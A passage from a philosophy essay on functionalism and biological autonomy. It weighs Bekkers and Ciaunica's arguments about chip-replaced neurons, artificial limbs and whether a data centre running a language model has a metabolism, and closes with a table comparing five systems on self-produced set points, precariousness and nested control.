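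A functionalist can reply that many of a neuron's effects are irrelevant to the mind. This is surely true of its weight, since a lighter replacement would not change anyone's thoughts, but it is less obvious for sodium or electrical rhythms. The replacement case therefore can't establish functionalism by itself, because we have to decide which effects matter before we can say that the chip does the same job.

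Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that gradual replacement with chips would make a person feel increasingly detached from herself until her experience stopped, while her behaviour stayed the same. They say that a report of no change after a complete replacement would be evidence against their view. But reporting is a behaviour, so if the chips preserve all her behaviour, she will report no change whether or not her experience has stopped. Her report therefore can't be used to test their prediction.

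Bekkers and Ciaunica also note that people with artificial limbs often describe them as unnatural or foreign. But an ordinary artificial limb isn't a functional copy of an arm, because it doesn't send the nervous system the signals that an arm does. They mention that artificial limbs perform better when surgeons reconnect nerves to living muscle and skin. They take this to show the importance of living tissue, but a functionalist would also expect a limb to feel more natural when it restores more of the missing signals.

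Replacing a single regulator in a neuron with a chip raises the same question as the case in which a researcher adjusted a neuron's channels from the laboratory. The neuron fires as before, but its set point is now a number in the chip rather than something the neuron produced itself. Anyone who thinks a system must produce its own set point to have a goal must therefore deny that input-output behaviour determines whether it has one.

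### A data centre's metabolism

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it usually runs on many processors in a data centre. Bekkers and Ciaunica consider the suggestion that a data centre has a metabolism because it takes in energy and gives out heat. They reply that the hardware has no stake in the program's survival. If someone cuts the power, the processors stop but don't decay, while an organism's body begins to break down as soon as its metabolism ends.

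The point about stakes is weak by itself, because an enzyme has no interest in its cell's survival either. The point about decay is better, because the language model, unlike a cell, did not make its own parts and does not repair them.

A data centre contains homeostatic loops. Its cooling system keeps the temperature within limits so that the processors don't have to shut down. But the cooling system's own software controls this, and it would do the same whatever program the processors were running. A company might also use the money it earns from a model to pay for the model's electricity. The model would then depend a little on its own activity, as the energy-seeking robot does, but only through the decisions of customers and managers, and its files would survive on a disk even if the company closed.

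Training adds another kind of feedback, in which a separate program measures the model's errors and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce them. Bekkers and Ciaunica discuss the objection that such systems are "grown" rather than built, and reply that training changes numbers on existing hardware, while an embryo builds its own body. Training and embryonic growth do differ in self-production, but on Dretske's account of function a trained model might still represent things.

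The table compares five systems on the three conditions.

| System | Self-produced set point? | Precarious existence? | Nested control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | No |
| Layered plant controller | Computed in part, but not home-made | No | Yes |
| Energy-seeking robot | Possibly computed, but not home-made | Partly: it stops without energy but stays intact | Only if its designers add it |
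| Language model in a data centre | No | No: its files survive without power | In training, an outer loop adjusts it; the building's loops are separate |
| Neuron | Home-made | Yes for the cell, but doubtful for its firing-rate control | At least partly |

The table has no row for a self-producing machine because none exists to assess. If someone built one that made its own controller and would fall apart if it stopped repairing itself, it could have the same entries as the neuron, with a "yes" for its control loop if the repairs depended on what that loop regulated.
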